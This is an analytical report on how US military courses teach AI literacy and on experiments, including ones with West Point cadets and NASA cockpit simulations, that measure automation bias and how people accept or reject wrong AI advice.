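In February 2026, Army War College instructors taught a two-day course called AI 201 to soldiers and civilians of the Pennsylvania National Guard. Shane Smith (2026), in *AI education enhances workforce productivity*, reports that the course covers seven skill areas. In one, task delegation, students decide which parts of a task AI can handle, which parts people should do without it, and where in the process AI belongs, if anywhere.

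Someone who keeps a task away from a model prevents the model's errors without having to spot them. This could matter most when errors are hardest to spot. If a staff officer knows that nobody will have time to check a casualty estimate, it may be sensible not to use a model for it, and the officer can decide this without being able to tell a right estimate from a wrong one.

One participant, a sergeant major, concluded that people need to know how to do a task themselves before they can use AI to help with it. The same independent knowledge lets a planner notice when an AI-generated strike plan has ignored the weather. But the instructor, Kelly Ihme, told students to make a habit of using AI. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, explain how that habit could weaken this knowledge, because people who let AI do their thinking may lose skills or never develop them. The research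 they cite comes mainly from medicine and civilian education, so it supports testing soldiers' skills over time but does not show that soldiers are losing them.

Ihme's advice to people who find AI frightening is "Trust but verify", as quoted by NGAUS, the National Guard's professional association. A student would still need to know how much checking a given task requires and what to check it against.

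#### Officers who build agents

The Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, where the Army educates mid-career officers, has the longest of the new general courses. DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman* (2026) describes a 48-hour elective that 130 students completed in the 2026 academic year. Nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience using AI in an operational setting. Instructors taught them how developers build and train language models, what tokens are and how models take in data. Each student then built an agent, a program that uses a language model to do a particular kind of task.

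The instructors compare this with learning how a rifle works, including what to do when it malfunctions. The comparison is a good argument for teaching the mechanics, but a soldier who knows at once that a rifle has jammed may not notice that a language model has invented a paragraph of doctrine, because the text looks as neat as before.

Building an agent might still teach people about failure. Builders will probably see wrong answers, look for the cause and try again, which gives them more experience of error than a lecture does. But they tend to test the agent on the questions they had in mind when they made it, and stop when those work. They also take some pride in the result. The people who later use the agent have not seen any of its failures.

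Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda of the Zambian army built Vanguard, an agent meant to help soldiers understand doctrine. A soldier who asks it a question presumably does not know the answer, and so is less able than the builder to recognise a mistake. The account of the elective does not mention whether students measured their agents' error rates or wrote down the agents' limits for later users. Either exercise would bring the course much closer to training in oversight.

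The elective will grow. An instructor expected the number of students leaving the college with AI skills to nearly triple the following year, and some of the elective's early lessons will move into the required curriculum.

#### Two weeks on data pipelines

The Advanced Builder Course, also at Fort Leavenworth, gave soldiers and civilian staff two weeks of more technical training in July 2026. They learned to extract text from raw documents, connect it to language models and build chat tools for querying operational data in plain English, according to EIN Presswire's *Advance Builder Course boosts Soldiers' data skills, strengthens operational readiness* (2026). Students said this part had the greatest effect because it cut the time to find information from hours to seconds.

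How much time such a tool saves depends on how long its answers take to check. Suppose an officer asks it which bridges in a district can carry a tank, and it lists four. The officer can check for commission errors, or bridges wrongly included, by looking up those four in the original reports, which might take ten minutes. An omission is much harder to find. If the tool has missed a fifth bridge, the answer gives no sign of it, and the only sure check may be the search of several hours that the tool was supposed to replace.

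An instructor could teach this while still using the tool, by having students search a small set of documents by hand and compare their results with the tool's to learn how often it misses something. The course description does not mention such an exercise. According to the description, the course goes beyond basic literacy and prepares people to turn raw data into decision support, so graduates will be making systems whose outputs other people have to judge.

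#### Training tied to the platform

The department also offers all its employees free GenAI.mil sessions, which it announced as "designed to build confidence in using AI". A workshop on the platform at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma filled its rooms past capacity, and smaller sessions covered prompts, agents and model behaviour, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center reports in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. The account does not specify whether "model behaviour" included failures.

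Major Christopher Clark, who leads the Marine Corps's work on AI, has said that training drives adoption. In MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD*, he describes some Marines as very hesitant and wants training to answer their questions, make them comfortable and show them uses that help in their jobs. This is a reasonable response to algorithm aversion, but the same training could also reassure someone whose doubts were justified, and the number of users would rise in both cases.

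Other initiatives have the same aim. A GenAI.mil task force places technical experts in units to speed up adoption, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The Marine Corps also planned an October 2026 hackathon where teams would build agents and other tools, ideally ready for immediate use (*Marine Corps to Host AI Hackathon Focused on GenAI.mil Agent Development*, MeriTalk, 2026).

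#### Six hours on questioning outputs

The 2026 course that comes closest to training in oversight is Air University's *Data Literacy Workshop*, which consisted of two three-hour sessions for faculty and staff at the Air Force's centre for professional military education. In the first, participants assessed data sources, looked for quality problems and practised asking better questions when using dashboards. In the second, they learned where AI systems succeed and fail, critiqued AI outputs and practised writing prompts.

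The training required no programming, which suggests that people without a technical background can learn to check results. The examples used educational data of the kind a college might hold, so participants had a good chance of recognising a strange result. A lecturer, for example, could check a prediction that a strong student will fail against what they already know about the student. It is unknown whether the habit of checking would carry over to drone images.

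### Duties to check, and where people might learn to do it

Under Marine Corps rules issued in January 2026, people who use generative AI must independently verify its results before putting them in official products, and they remain accountable for what they produce. Kristen Smith (2026), in *Marine Corps Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise Generative AI Platform*, reports that the rules also warn of inaccurate, biased or incomplete outputs. It would be hard to teach Marines how to verify results in 45 minutes along with everything else in the basic course.

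Users felt the lack of guidance as soon as GenAI.mil launched. Most of the current and former defence staff who spoke to DefenseScoop at the time were struggling to decide how much to trust it, if at all. They were self-selected and most were anonymous, so their views may not be typical.

Britain has a broader rule. The Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), puts into practice the ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. One of them requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. What this requires depends on what counts as "appropriate", as with "sufficiently" in the Political Declaration. JSP 936 is a policy for AI systems, not a syllabus, so it doesn't show how many hours British operators spend learning to check an output, or whether anyone tests them.

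American schools teach some foreign officers. The Leavenworth elective included students from allied and partner countries, and Simukonda thought the approach could transfer to other armies. American teaching habits could spread this way, including judging a course by what its students build.

A general course may be the wrong place to learn about a particular system's errors. Cruickshank argues that ordinary users should learn to detect when AI is not working properly, but because malfunctions differ so much between systems, he would teach this largely in new equipment training, which the Army gives when it issues equipment. He compares the workforce to military medicine, in which every soldier learns emergency procedures, medics know more, and surgeons know most. On this view, the 45-minute course only has to teach Marines that models can be wrong, and the record of errors by terrain and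 season comes with the system.

This is the best defence of short general courses, but it depends on the later training being good. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven, its AI-enabled battlefield management system, to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Practising on a chatbot does not teach a Marine how Maven fails. Equipment training can also teach operators to trust a system too much, as happened with Patriot crews.

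### The courses side by side

A dash in the table means the public description does not mention the item. The first four courses date from before 2025, and the other six date from 2025 or 2026.

| Course | Length | Data quality | Statistics and base rates | Model failure | Using tools | Building tools | Practice in rejecting wrong outputs | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Literacy 101 | 10 hours (16 in one account) | Yes | Basic analysis | — | — | — | — | — |
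| Special operations intelligence brigade | — | Yes, including biased training data | Model performance | Yes | Secondary | Extra study for some students | Prompts to check for bias and error | — |
| Intelligence warrant officers' advanced course (AI part) | — | — | — | Yes | Possible uses | Plan for a solution | — | — |
| Signal School Data Foundations | 80 hours | Data governance | Statistical methods | — | — | — | — | — |
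| Air University workshop | 6 hours | Yes | — | Yes | Prompts | — | Critique of AI outputs | — |
| AI 201 | 2 days | — | — | Partly, in choosing tasks for AI | Yes | — | — | — |
| Staff College elective | 48 hours | How models take in data | — | — | Yes | Yes | — | Each student builds an agent |
| Marine Corps basic course | 45 minutes | — | — | "Responsible use" | Yes | — | — | Record of completion |
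| Advanced Builder Course | 2 weeks | Preparing documents | — | — | Yes | Yes | — | Daily reviews with students |
| GenAI.mil sessions | — | — | — | — | Yes | Agents, at one base | — | — |

All six newer courses involve using AI tools, but only the Air University workshop explicitly covers where AI fails, compared with two of the four older courses. None of the ten descriptions mentions base rates, although a statistics lesson could easily include them.

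The documents indicate that organisers now present AI training mainly as a way to get people using and building things. The Marine Corps order is the firmest evidence, because the aim is stated in the order itself and does not depend on what a journalist chose to emphasise. The documents do not show whether the newer courses spend more time on using tools than on checking them, because almost none of the courses publishes a timetable. Even the Air University listing does not give the split in its second session between criticising outputs and writing prompts. A 48-hour elective could include ten hours on errors, and a public affairs writer might still reasonably prefer to describe the agents.

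The difference in audience explains some of this. The special operations brigade was training analysts, whose job is to doubt evidence, while the Marine Corps is training people of every job and rank. The tools also differ. An industry adviser quoted by MeriTalk thought GenAI.mil had succeeded because the department aimed it at paperwork and kept agents away from operational decisions. An error in a draft leave policy is annoying but correctable. For such work, a course that mainly overcomes reluctance could do more good than harm.

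The boundary is not firm, though. The Advanced Builder Course covers operational data and planning in large-scale combat, and graduates of the Leavenworth elective take their agents to their next units. Someone who learned to rely on a chatbot for memos may accept the outputs of a system that marks targets just as readily.

### What counts as a result

These courses publish different kinds of outcomes. The Marine Corps records who has finished. The Leavenworth elective reports 130 graduates with their agents, and its instructors say that everyone met the learning objective of becoming a "Soldier Developer". The 513th Military Intelligence Brigade claimed greater data literacy among its 450 graduates but gave no scores from before or after the training.

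Almost all the other evidence is opinion. An instructor on the network command's course was pleased to see people "gain more confidence in data literacy". The organisers of the Advanced Builder Course inferred "high absorption" of difficult concepts from daily reviews with students. A participant in AI 201 wanted more such courses. These comments can help show whether a class was clear or well run. But confidence is a poor measure of discernment, because students can become more confident without becoming more discerning.

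Completed agents are better evidence, because building one takes some skill in making a tool do what its builder wants. But an officer could build an excellent agent and still accept most of the wrong answers that somebody else's agent produces.

An instructor could test discernment directly by showing students 40 short AI outputs, half of them wrong, with the source material that a user would normally have, and scoring their judgments with d′. At 30 seconds per output, the test would take 20 minutes, about as long as watching half of the Marine Corps course.

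Such a test would be too short to certify an individual student. A student who accepts 30% of wrong outputs in the long run would typically accept between four and eight of the 20 wrong ones, and one who accepts 20% could easily get a similar score. The test would be much better for evaluating the course. The 130 students at Leavenworth would make 2,600 judgements of wrong outputs, enough to estimate the average acceptance rate to within about one percentage point if the judgements were independent. The real margin would be wider because all the students would see the same items.

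The college would also need a comparison group. Officers who choose an AI elective are probably more interested in AI than those who don't, and might have scored higher on the test even before the course. If more officers apply than there are places, the college could assign places by lottery and give the same test to those who missed out.

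## Experiments on identifying aircraft: the public and West Point cadets

None of the course descriptions reports a test like that. The closest military evidence comes from two linked experiments in which people identified aircraft, saw advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the first, which polling firms ran on the public in nine countries in 2022. The paper was published in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to West Point cadets in May 2025.

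Neither experiment taught participants about AI. Both compared people who already differed in what they knew about it, so the results can show whether knowledge and good judgement are correlated, but not whether one causes the other.

### The task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could use three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In five practice rounds they had no time limit and learned at once whether they were right.

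Ten test rounds followed, five easier and then five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and something obscured part of the aircraft. In the harder rounds they could not see one of the three features at all, so nobody could be sure of the answer by looking. A round went like this:

1. The participant identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy.
2. A message gave the opinion of a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. It described the teammate either as having had "extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or as still undergoing both.
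3. The participant saw their first answer again, and kept it or changed it.

Participants received no advice in about one round in nine, and their first answer was final. In the other rounds, the researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or an analyst, whether the message described that source as fully tested, and whether the advice was right.

Because the experiments recorded participants' first answers before giving them advice, a changed answer shows that the advice had an effect. Ordinary records of decisions lack this first answer, so when an analyst agrees with a machine, nobody can tell whether they would have reached the same view alone.

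But answering first may itself change how people treat advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje tested showing people an AI's opinion only on request, or only when it contradicted their own. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also disregarded it more often when it was right. An analyst whose screen shows a box from the start has no first answer to defend, and may accept more advice than these participants did.

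The advice was also much less accurate than its description suggested. Half of the advice conditions were accurate and half inaccurate, so the "extensively tested" algorithm was apparently right only about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Participants had no way of knowing this, so it would be unfair to call them biased for believing what they were told. The experiments can still show how people respond to right or wrong advice, but not whether their trust matched the system's real reliability.

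### A curve that rises and then falls

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Five were Western (Australia, Britain, France, Sweden and the United States), and the other four were China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. In China and Russia, they surveyed only people in cities.

The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, named after two psychologists who reported that people with little skill in something tend to overrate their ability. Later work described a "beginner's bubble", in which complete novices are cautious but people who have learned a little quickly become too sure of themselves. If the same pattern held for AI, people who knew nothing about it would be wary, those who knew a little would think they understood it, and those who knew a lot would understand its limits.

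To test this, Horowitz and Kahn gave each person an AI background score between 0 and 1. It combined three things:

- Familiarity, such as having heard about AI in the news or having studied it.
- Experience, meaning programming and the use of applications that contain AI, along with whether the person realised that they do.
- Knowledge, measured with two quiz questions.

Familiarity and experience each made up two fifths of the score. Knowledge made up just one fifth, because the quiz that measured it was so hard that only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions correctly.

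The researchers then estimated how often people at each level changed their answer after AI advice, controlling for factors such as age, education and country.

| AI background measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the 16% needs care. The curve comes from an equation in which background, *b*, changes the log odds of switching (a scale that statisticians use for probabilities) by this amount:

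1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

The first term raises the curve and the second lowers it. With a starting point of 20%, the equation gives 25% at *b* = 0.42 and 16% at *b* = 1. The 16% is an extrapolation, because the highest score listed in the study's summary statistics is 0.86. At that score the equation gives about 19%, so the best-informed people in the sample were about as ready to change their answers as the least informed.

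The location of the peak is also uncertain. When Horowitz and Kahn averaged the responses without adjustment, switching peaked near a score of 0.2, close to the average person's. Their equation puts the peak at about twice that score. Three quarters of the sample scored below roughly 0.31, so if the equation is right, most people were in the range where switching rises with the score, and the evidence that it falls at higher scores comes from a minority.

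#### More switching is not the same as more bias

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the hump in the curve as automation bias, but the curve includes every changed answer, even those where the algorithm's advice corrected a person's mistake. In signal detection terms, it measures how readily people accept advice, not how well they tell good advice from bad.

Another of their results comes closer to measuring discernment. Among people who had identified fewer than 60% of the practice aircraft correctly, they counted how many changes of answer were improvements. The share was about 50% for those with little AI background, which random switching might produce, and nearly 70% for those with the most. This is the best sign in the study that knowing about AI helps people choose which advice to take. However, it covers only people who were poor at the task, and very few people had high background scores,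 so the 70% may be imprecise.

Skill at identifying aircraft affected how often people switched their answers about as much as AI background did. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those who got them all right switched 18% of the time. Those with perfect practice scores also paid more attention to how well tested the algorithm was, switching about 20% of the time for the tested version and 16% for the other. An hour of training in aircraft identification might therefore be as useful to an air-defence school as an hour on machine learning.

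### What the curve could mean for a short course

If the curve describes how a person changes as they learn, a short course could make a novice more likely to accept AI advice. Suppose a 45-minute course raises a Marine's background score from zero to 0.2. Horowitz and Kahn's equation would put the Marine's chance of changing an answer after AI advice at about 23%, up from 20% before the course. A much longer course that raised the score to 0.42 would increase the chance to 25%. The chance would not fall back to 20% until the score reached 0.83, close to the highest in the sample.

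The curve for familiarity rises furthest, from 19% to 29%. A brief introduction probably adds more familiarity than technical knowledge. It teaches people the vocabulary and shows them some successes, but perhaps too few failures for them to learn when to hesitate.

Accepting the system's advice more often would still help if the system were more accurate than the Marine. If the advice were as poor as in the experiment, a Marine who was any good at the task would lose more right answers than they gained.

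The study is cross-sectional, comparing different people at one moment, so it can't establish that a course would have this effect. People with middling scores may differ from novices in traits the researchers did not measure, such as curiosity or a liking for new technology, and these could affect both how much they have read about AI and how readily they take its advice. A compulsory course would give the same knowledge to people who lack those traits, and they might respond to the advice differently.

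Another weakness is that the main equation uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, because many people declined or were unable to answer questions about politics or their attitudes to AI. People who answer "don't know" to questions about AI probably know little about it, so those excluded may come disproportionately from the low end of the curve, where it starts to rise.

The overconfidence explanation is also an inference. Horowitz and Kahn used practice scores as a proxy for confidence, but these measured skill at identifying aircraft. They did not compare how well people thought they understood AI with what they actually knew. Middling participants might switch more because they are overconfident about AI, or because they have mostly used AI that works, such as translation software.

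By contrast, a study of ChatGPT users found that people of every skill level overestimated how well they had done, and that the more AI-literate users did so most, according to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. RealKM's *AI is changing the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (2025) describes what appears to be the same finding, from the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*. Participants were judging their own performance rather than deciding whether to follow advice, but the result is a reason to doubt that overconfidence reliably fades as people learn more about AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also warn that automation bias can cause knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, though they count training among the remedies.

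### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues thought West Point cadets might rely too much on AI because battle puts pressure on officers to decide quickly, or because cadets know their own limits but lack the technical background to know the AI's. They also thought the cadets' education might protect them from relying on it too much. West Point teaches every cadet some skills in working with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine".

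The researchers emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The two groups therefore match on age and, roughly, on education, but differ in sex (72% of the cadets were men, against 43% of the public) and country, since the public sample came from all nine countries.

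| Measure | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Changed answer when the adviser was fully tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
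| "Algorithm aversion", out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

#### Wrong advice

The cadets gave up a right answer for the algorithm's wrong one less than half as often as the public did. They made 20 of these commission errors in 516 rounds, and the public made 143 in 1,592. Kahn and colleagues counted only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

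The study's second pair of figures, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, measures nearly the same thing as the first but covers only the rounds with wrong advice, about half the total. Cadets followed the wrong advice in 20 of 258 such rounds (7.8%), and the public did so in 143 of 796 (18.0%). The published figures differ slightly because they come from a regression that adjusts for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. In that regression, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's. The estimate is imprecise because the cadets made so few errors, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

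If anything, these percentages understate the gap in behaviour, because only someone whose first answer was right could give up a right answer. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the cadets would have received wrong advice after about 199 right answers and given up 10% of them, while the public would have received it after about 414 and given up 35%.

#### Right advice

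The two groups had almost identical rates of "algorithm aversion" when the advice was right, at 44.4% and 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues concluded that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice, and that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice.

The counts do not support either conclusion very well. The algorithm's advice should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers recorded aversion in 229. If the cadet had kept a wrong answer in all 229, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong almost nine times in ten. But the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of the 229 must be rounds in which the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed.

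Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their first answers. The measure also appears to treat participants who agreed with the algorithm from the start as averse to it.

The number of corrections that cadets accepted cannot be recovered reliably. Subtracting 229 from 258 gives about 29, but 258 is an expected number. By chance, the actual number could easily have been 247 or 269, which would change the corrections to 18 or 40. Without the actual counts, d′ cannot be calculated for either group. The cadets made fewer commission errors, but it is unknown whether they also rejected more good advice.

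#### Advice from a tested system

The cadets' other distinctive result was that they paid attention to testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the message described the adviser as fully tested, and it made little difference to them whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. The matched public responded to neither. (The study's summary statistics give overall switching rates roughly twice as high as those in the table, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, with no explanation. The contrast between the groups is safer than the exact levels.)

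AI literacy should teach people to ask whether anybody has tested a system in the conditions at hand. To their credit, the cadets acted on the answer when they had it, though this is a coarser skill than spotting an error. In this experiment the tested adviser was apparently no more accurate than the untested one, so responding to the label made the cadets more willing to accept the tested adviser's advice whether it was right or wrong. With a real system, the label would usually be some guide to accuracy, provided that the testing was honest and the conditions had not changed.

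#### Attitudes

Cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public and also more worried about it. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agree with a statement minus the percentage who disagree:

| Statement about AI | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| It is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| It is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
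| It is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| It is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The groups scored almost the same on the researchers' overall scale of trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59, but they differed in particular beliefs, which a general questionnaire on trust would not have shown. Cadets tended to doubt that AI is more accurate than people, an issue close to the question they faced in each round.

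### Did West Point's teaching make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues write that cadets' training appears to make appropriate use of AI more likely, but that they cannot definitively prove it. The headline of Defense One's 2026 article, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, leaves out most of that caution.

The result hardest to reconcile with the training explanation comes from the researchers' own regression. If cadets resisted wrong advice because they knew more about AI, people with higher AI background scores should have made fewer of these errors, but the estimated effect was close to zero and very slightly in the opposite direction. Controlling for AI background and the other measured differences also left the gap between cadets and the public almost unchanged, so the score did not capture whatever protected the cadets.

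There are two ways to defend the training explanation against this. First, the regression tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve that rises and then falls. Second, the score may be a poor measure of what West Point teaches. One quiz question asks people to pick out the main types of machine learning, which a cadet could answer without knowing how a classifier fails in snow. Military education also includes practice in making decisions under pressure, which may matter more than knowledge of AI.

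Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets do better because they have moved further along the curve, past the overconfident beginners, but the curve gives this explanation little support. The cadets' average score was 0.41, and the peak is at 0.42 according to the equation from the first experiment. If the scores were comparable, the average cadet would be almost exactly at the point of greatest readiness to accept advice. The unadjusted averages, which peak near 0.2, fit the explanation better. The comparison is rough because scores in the second study were weighted more heavily toward knowledge and included science and engineering degrees.

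#### Better at recognising aircraft

A simpler explanation is that the cadets could tell the aircraft apart, as their 77% score in practice shows. The public scored 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that many were guessing even with unlimited time. Some may not have understood the task, and some may have been clicking through a paid survey.

A cadet who recognises the tail of an enemy aircraft has good reason to overrule an algorithm that classifies it as friendly. Someone who cannot tell the difference, and who has read that the algorithm was extensively tested, is sensible to follow it. If the algorithm is wrong, the researchers would record a commission error, but the error would reflect the person's inability to identify aircraft rather than how they use AI.

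The gap remains after the regression controls for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. Someone who would identify 60% of aircraft correctly in the long run would get at least four out of five about a third of the time, so people with the same practice score could differ considerably in skill. Practice scores also might not reflect differences in effort during the timed rounds at all.

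#### Different people, countries and years

Cadets apply to West Point and the academy selects among them, so they may have been more careful, more competitive or more confident in their own judgement than the public before anyone taught them about AI. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

The regression did not control for nationality, which could also matter. The study compares young Americans with young people from nine countries, and attitudes to AI differ between countries. Restricting the public sample to Americans would remove that problem but leave a much smaller group.

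Kahn and colleagues spend more time on the three-year gap between the surveys. The public answered in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cadets answered in 2025. The researchers give three replies:

- Identifying an aircraft from its wings and tail is no easier or harder in 2025 than in 2022, and does not depend on knowledge of technology.
- It is unclear that ordinary people, especially outside the United States, learned much about AI in those years. Most would still be at an early stage of knowledge.
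- The difference that matters most is the cadets' training, and the age of the public survey does not distort the public's results.

The first reply is right about the task, but the concern is how people treat the advice. By 2025 many people had seen a chatbot invent a fact or a source, which could make anyone warier, even without a course. The researchers accept that the spread of AI tools since 2022 must account for part of the cadets' higher AI background. The third reply is circular, because training is one of several differences between the groups.

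Giving the task to American civilian students in 2025 would have removed the differences in country and date. Testing cadets when they arrive at West Point and again before they graduate would address much of the selection problem, although they would also grow older and use more AI in between. To get a firmer answer, researchers would need to teach some people and not others, and then compare the two groups.

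#### Other soldiers, other errors

Defense One quotes Michael Horowitz, a co-author of both studies and a former Pentagon official, as saying that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". He also thinks the cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military. A cadet has years of education to absorb these habits, while a Marine may have only the 45-minute course. Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid-career officers.

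They also point out that an organisation can cause over-reliance even if no individual is biased. If a unit's standing procedures require operators to accept a system's output, a well-trained lieutenant may accept an incorrect output because those are the orders. The experiment placed each cadet alone with a picture, so it did not test the effect of that pressure.

The experiment also did not test omission errors. Every round included an aircraft, and participants who received no advice could not revise their first answer. A test of omission would need some pictures with a partly hidden aircraft that the algorithm had failed to flag, and would measure whether people still searched them. The cadets' better record on wrong advice does not show that they would find a launcher the algorithm had failed to mark.

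A larger Israeli study suggests that reliance depends on the stakes. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Misidentifying an aircraft in a 12-minute survey harms nobody, so the cadets' behaviour may be a poor guide to what they would do with civilians near the target.

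The Israeli personnel became less averse when the system explained its recommendations, and the abstract describes their evaluations as more thoughtful. But according to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The same explanation might therefore help one operator question a recommendation and persuade another to accept it.

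## Teaching experiments: does instruction change reliance?

The cadet study compared people who already knew different amounts about AI. Researchers can better test cause and effect by teaching people something and measuring what they know or do afterwards, ideally alongside a similar group that was not taught. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, tried this on a small scale with a US Navy programme, adding AI lessons to a six-week course for robotics warfare specialists, who work with robots that use AI but do not develop the AI.

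### Robotics trainees and a missing module

The researchers designed eight modules and taught six, which covered what AI can and cannot do, data quality, bias and troubleshooting, hardware, computer vision, and ethics. In each module, trainees took a short quiz, worked through exercises in a simulated environment, applied the lesson to a naval problem, and took the same quiz again.

The researchers left out two modules, one on language models and one on "Decision Support and Uncertainty", because they considered them less relevant to robotics. That is reasonable for people who will run robots, but the decision-support module was the closest to the analyst's problem of what to do with a score of 0.87.

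Thirteen people took the course in the summer of 2024 and another 13 in March 2025. Only five of the first group came from the Navy, and the other eight were from community colleges. Participants' quiz scores rose clearly, but their scores on a broader AI-literacy test did not rise significantly in either year, even after the researchers rewrote much of the test for the second group. A group of 13 is large enough to reliably detect only a large improvement, and fewer people in the first group may have taken the final test. The number was three according to the article's text, but 12 according to its table.

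In the second group, scores on the data-literacy questions fell significantly. Bogart and colleagues think this is because the questions used technical terms that the course had not emphasised. The fall could also be due to chance, because testing nine categories makes it more likely that at least one will show a significant change.

The researchers also discarded a question that trainees answered worse after the course. It concerned "black box" AI, whose inner workings the user cannot see. The most common answer marked wrong was that the worst problem with such systems is that people may trust their decisions without question. The researchers found this answer plausible, and an instructor worried about automation bias might consider it a good one.

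#### Did the test scores predict performance?

After the second course, the trainees competed against five early-career intelligence specialists. Four tasks involved AI. Competitors collected and labelled photographs for a robot that would detect intruders, explained their choices in writing, and answered multiple-choice questions about naval scenarios. They also trained an object-recognition program on pictures from a three-minute robot run.

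Ten people had a full set of scores. The table shows how closely two of the written tests tracked the other tasks, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Competition task | Correlation with the AI-literacy test | Correlation with the scenario questions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling photographs | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Explaining choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training a program to recognise objects | 0.43 | 0.61 |

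Bogart and colleagues conclude that the scenario questions are the better measure of applied AI literacy. This is sensible, since answering such a question can take more understanding than remembering a definition. One describes a model that predicts landing-gear failures and asks what happens when engineers' reports contain only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". But these data, from ten people, cannot establish which test is better. The true correlation behind the 0.61 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9, and the one behind the 0.43 from about −0.3 to 0.8.

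The Navy study shows how hard it is to measure AI literacy, but it does not test whether teaching it changes reliance. Trainees answered the scenario questions only once, after the course, so nobody knows whether the course improved their answers. None of the four tasks asked them to accept or reject a series of machine recommendations.

### Warning people about automation bias

Older laboratory work on cockpits did test reliance directly. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters told all the students that the aid sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions, but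 that the gauges and map were always right.

In the first experiment, 80 students worked either with the aid or without it. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, and those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or map would have revealed each error. They still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89% compared with 84%, because the aid was usually right.

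These students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. A course that teaches people that a system makes mistakes may therefore change what they believe about it without changing how often they check it.

#### Three ways to give the instructions

For a second experiment, Skitka's team recruited 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs, and gave them one of three sets of instructions.

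| What the experimenters told participants | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| People tend to over-rely on such aids, making errors of omission and commission, and must check them | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. Errors did not change significantly when people were ordered to check, when the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction, or when a second crew member shared responsibility for monitoring. On this evidence, rules that require users to verify what generative AI produces, such as the Marine Corps's, need to come with an explanation of how and why people fail to follow them.

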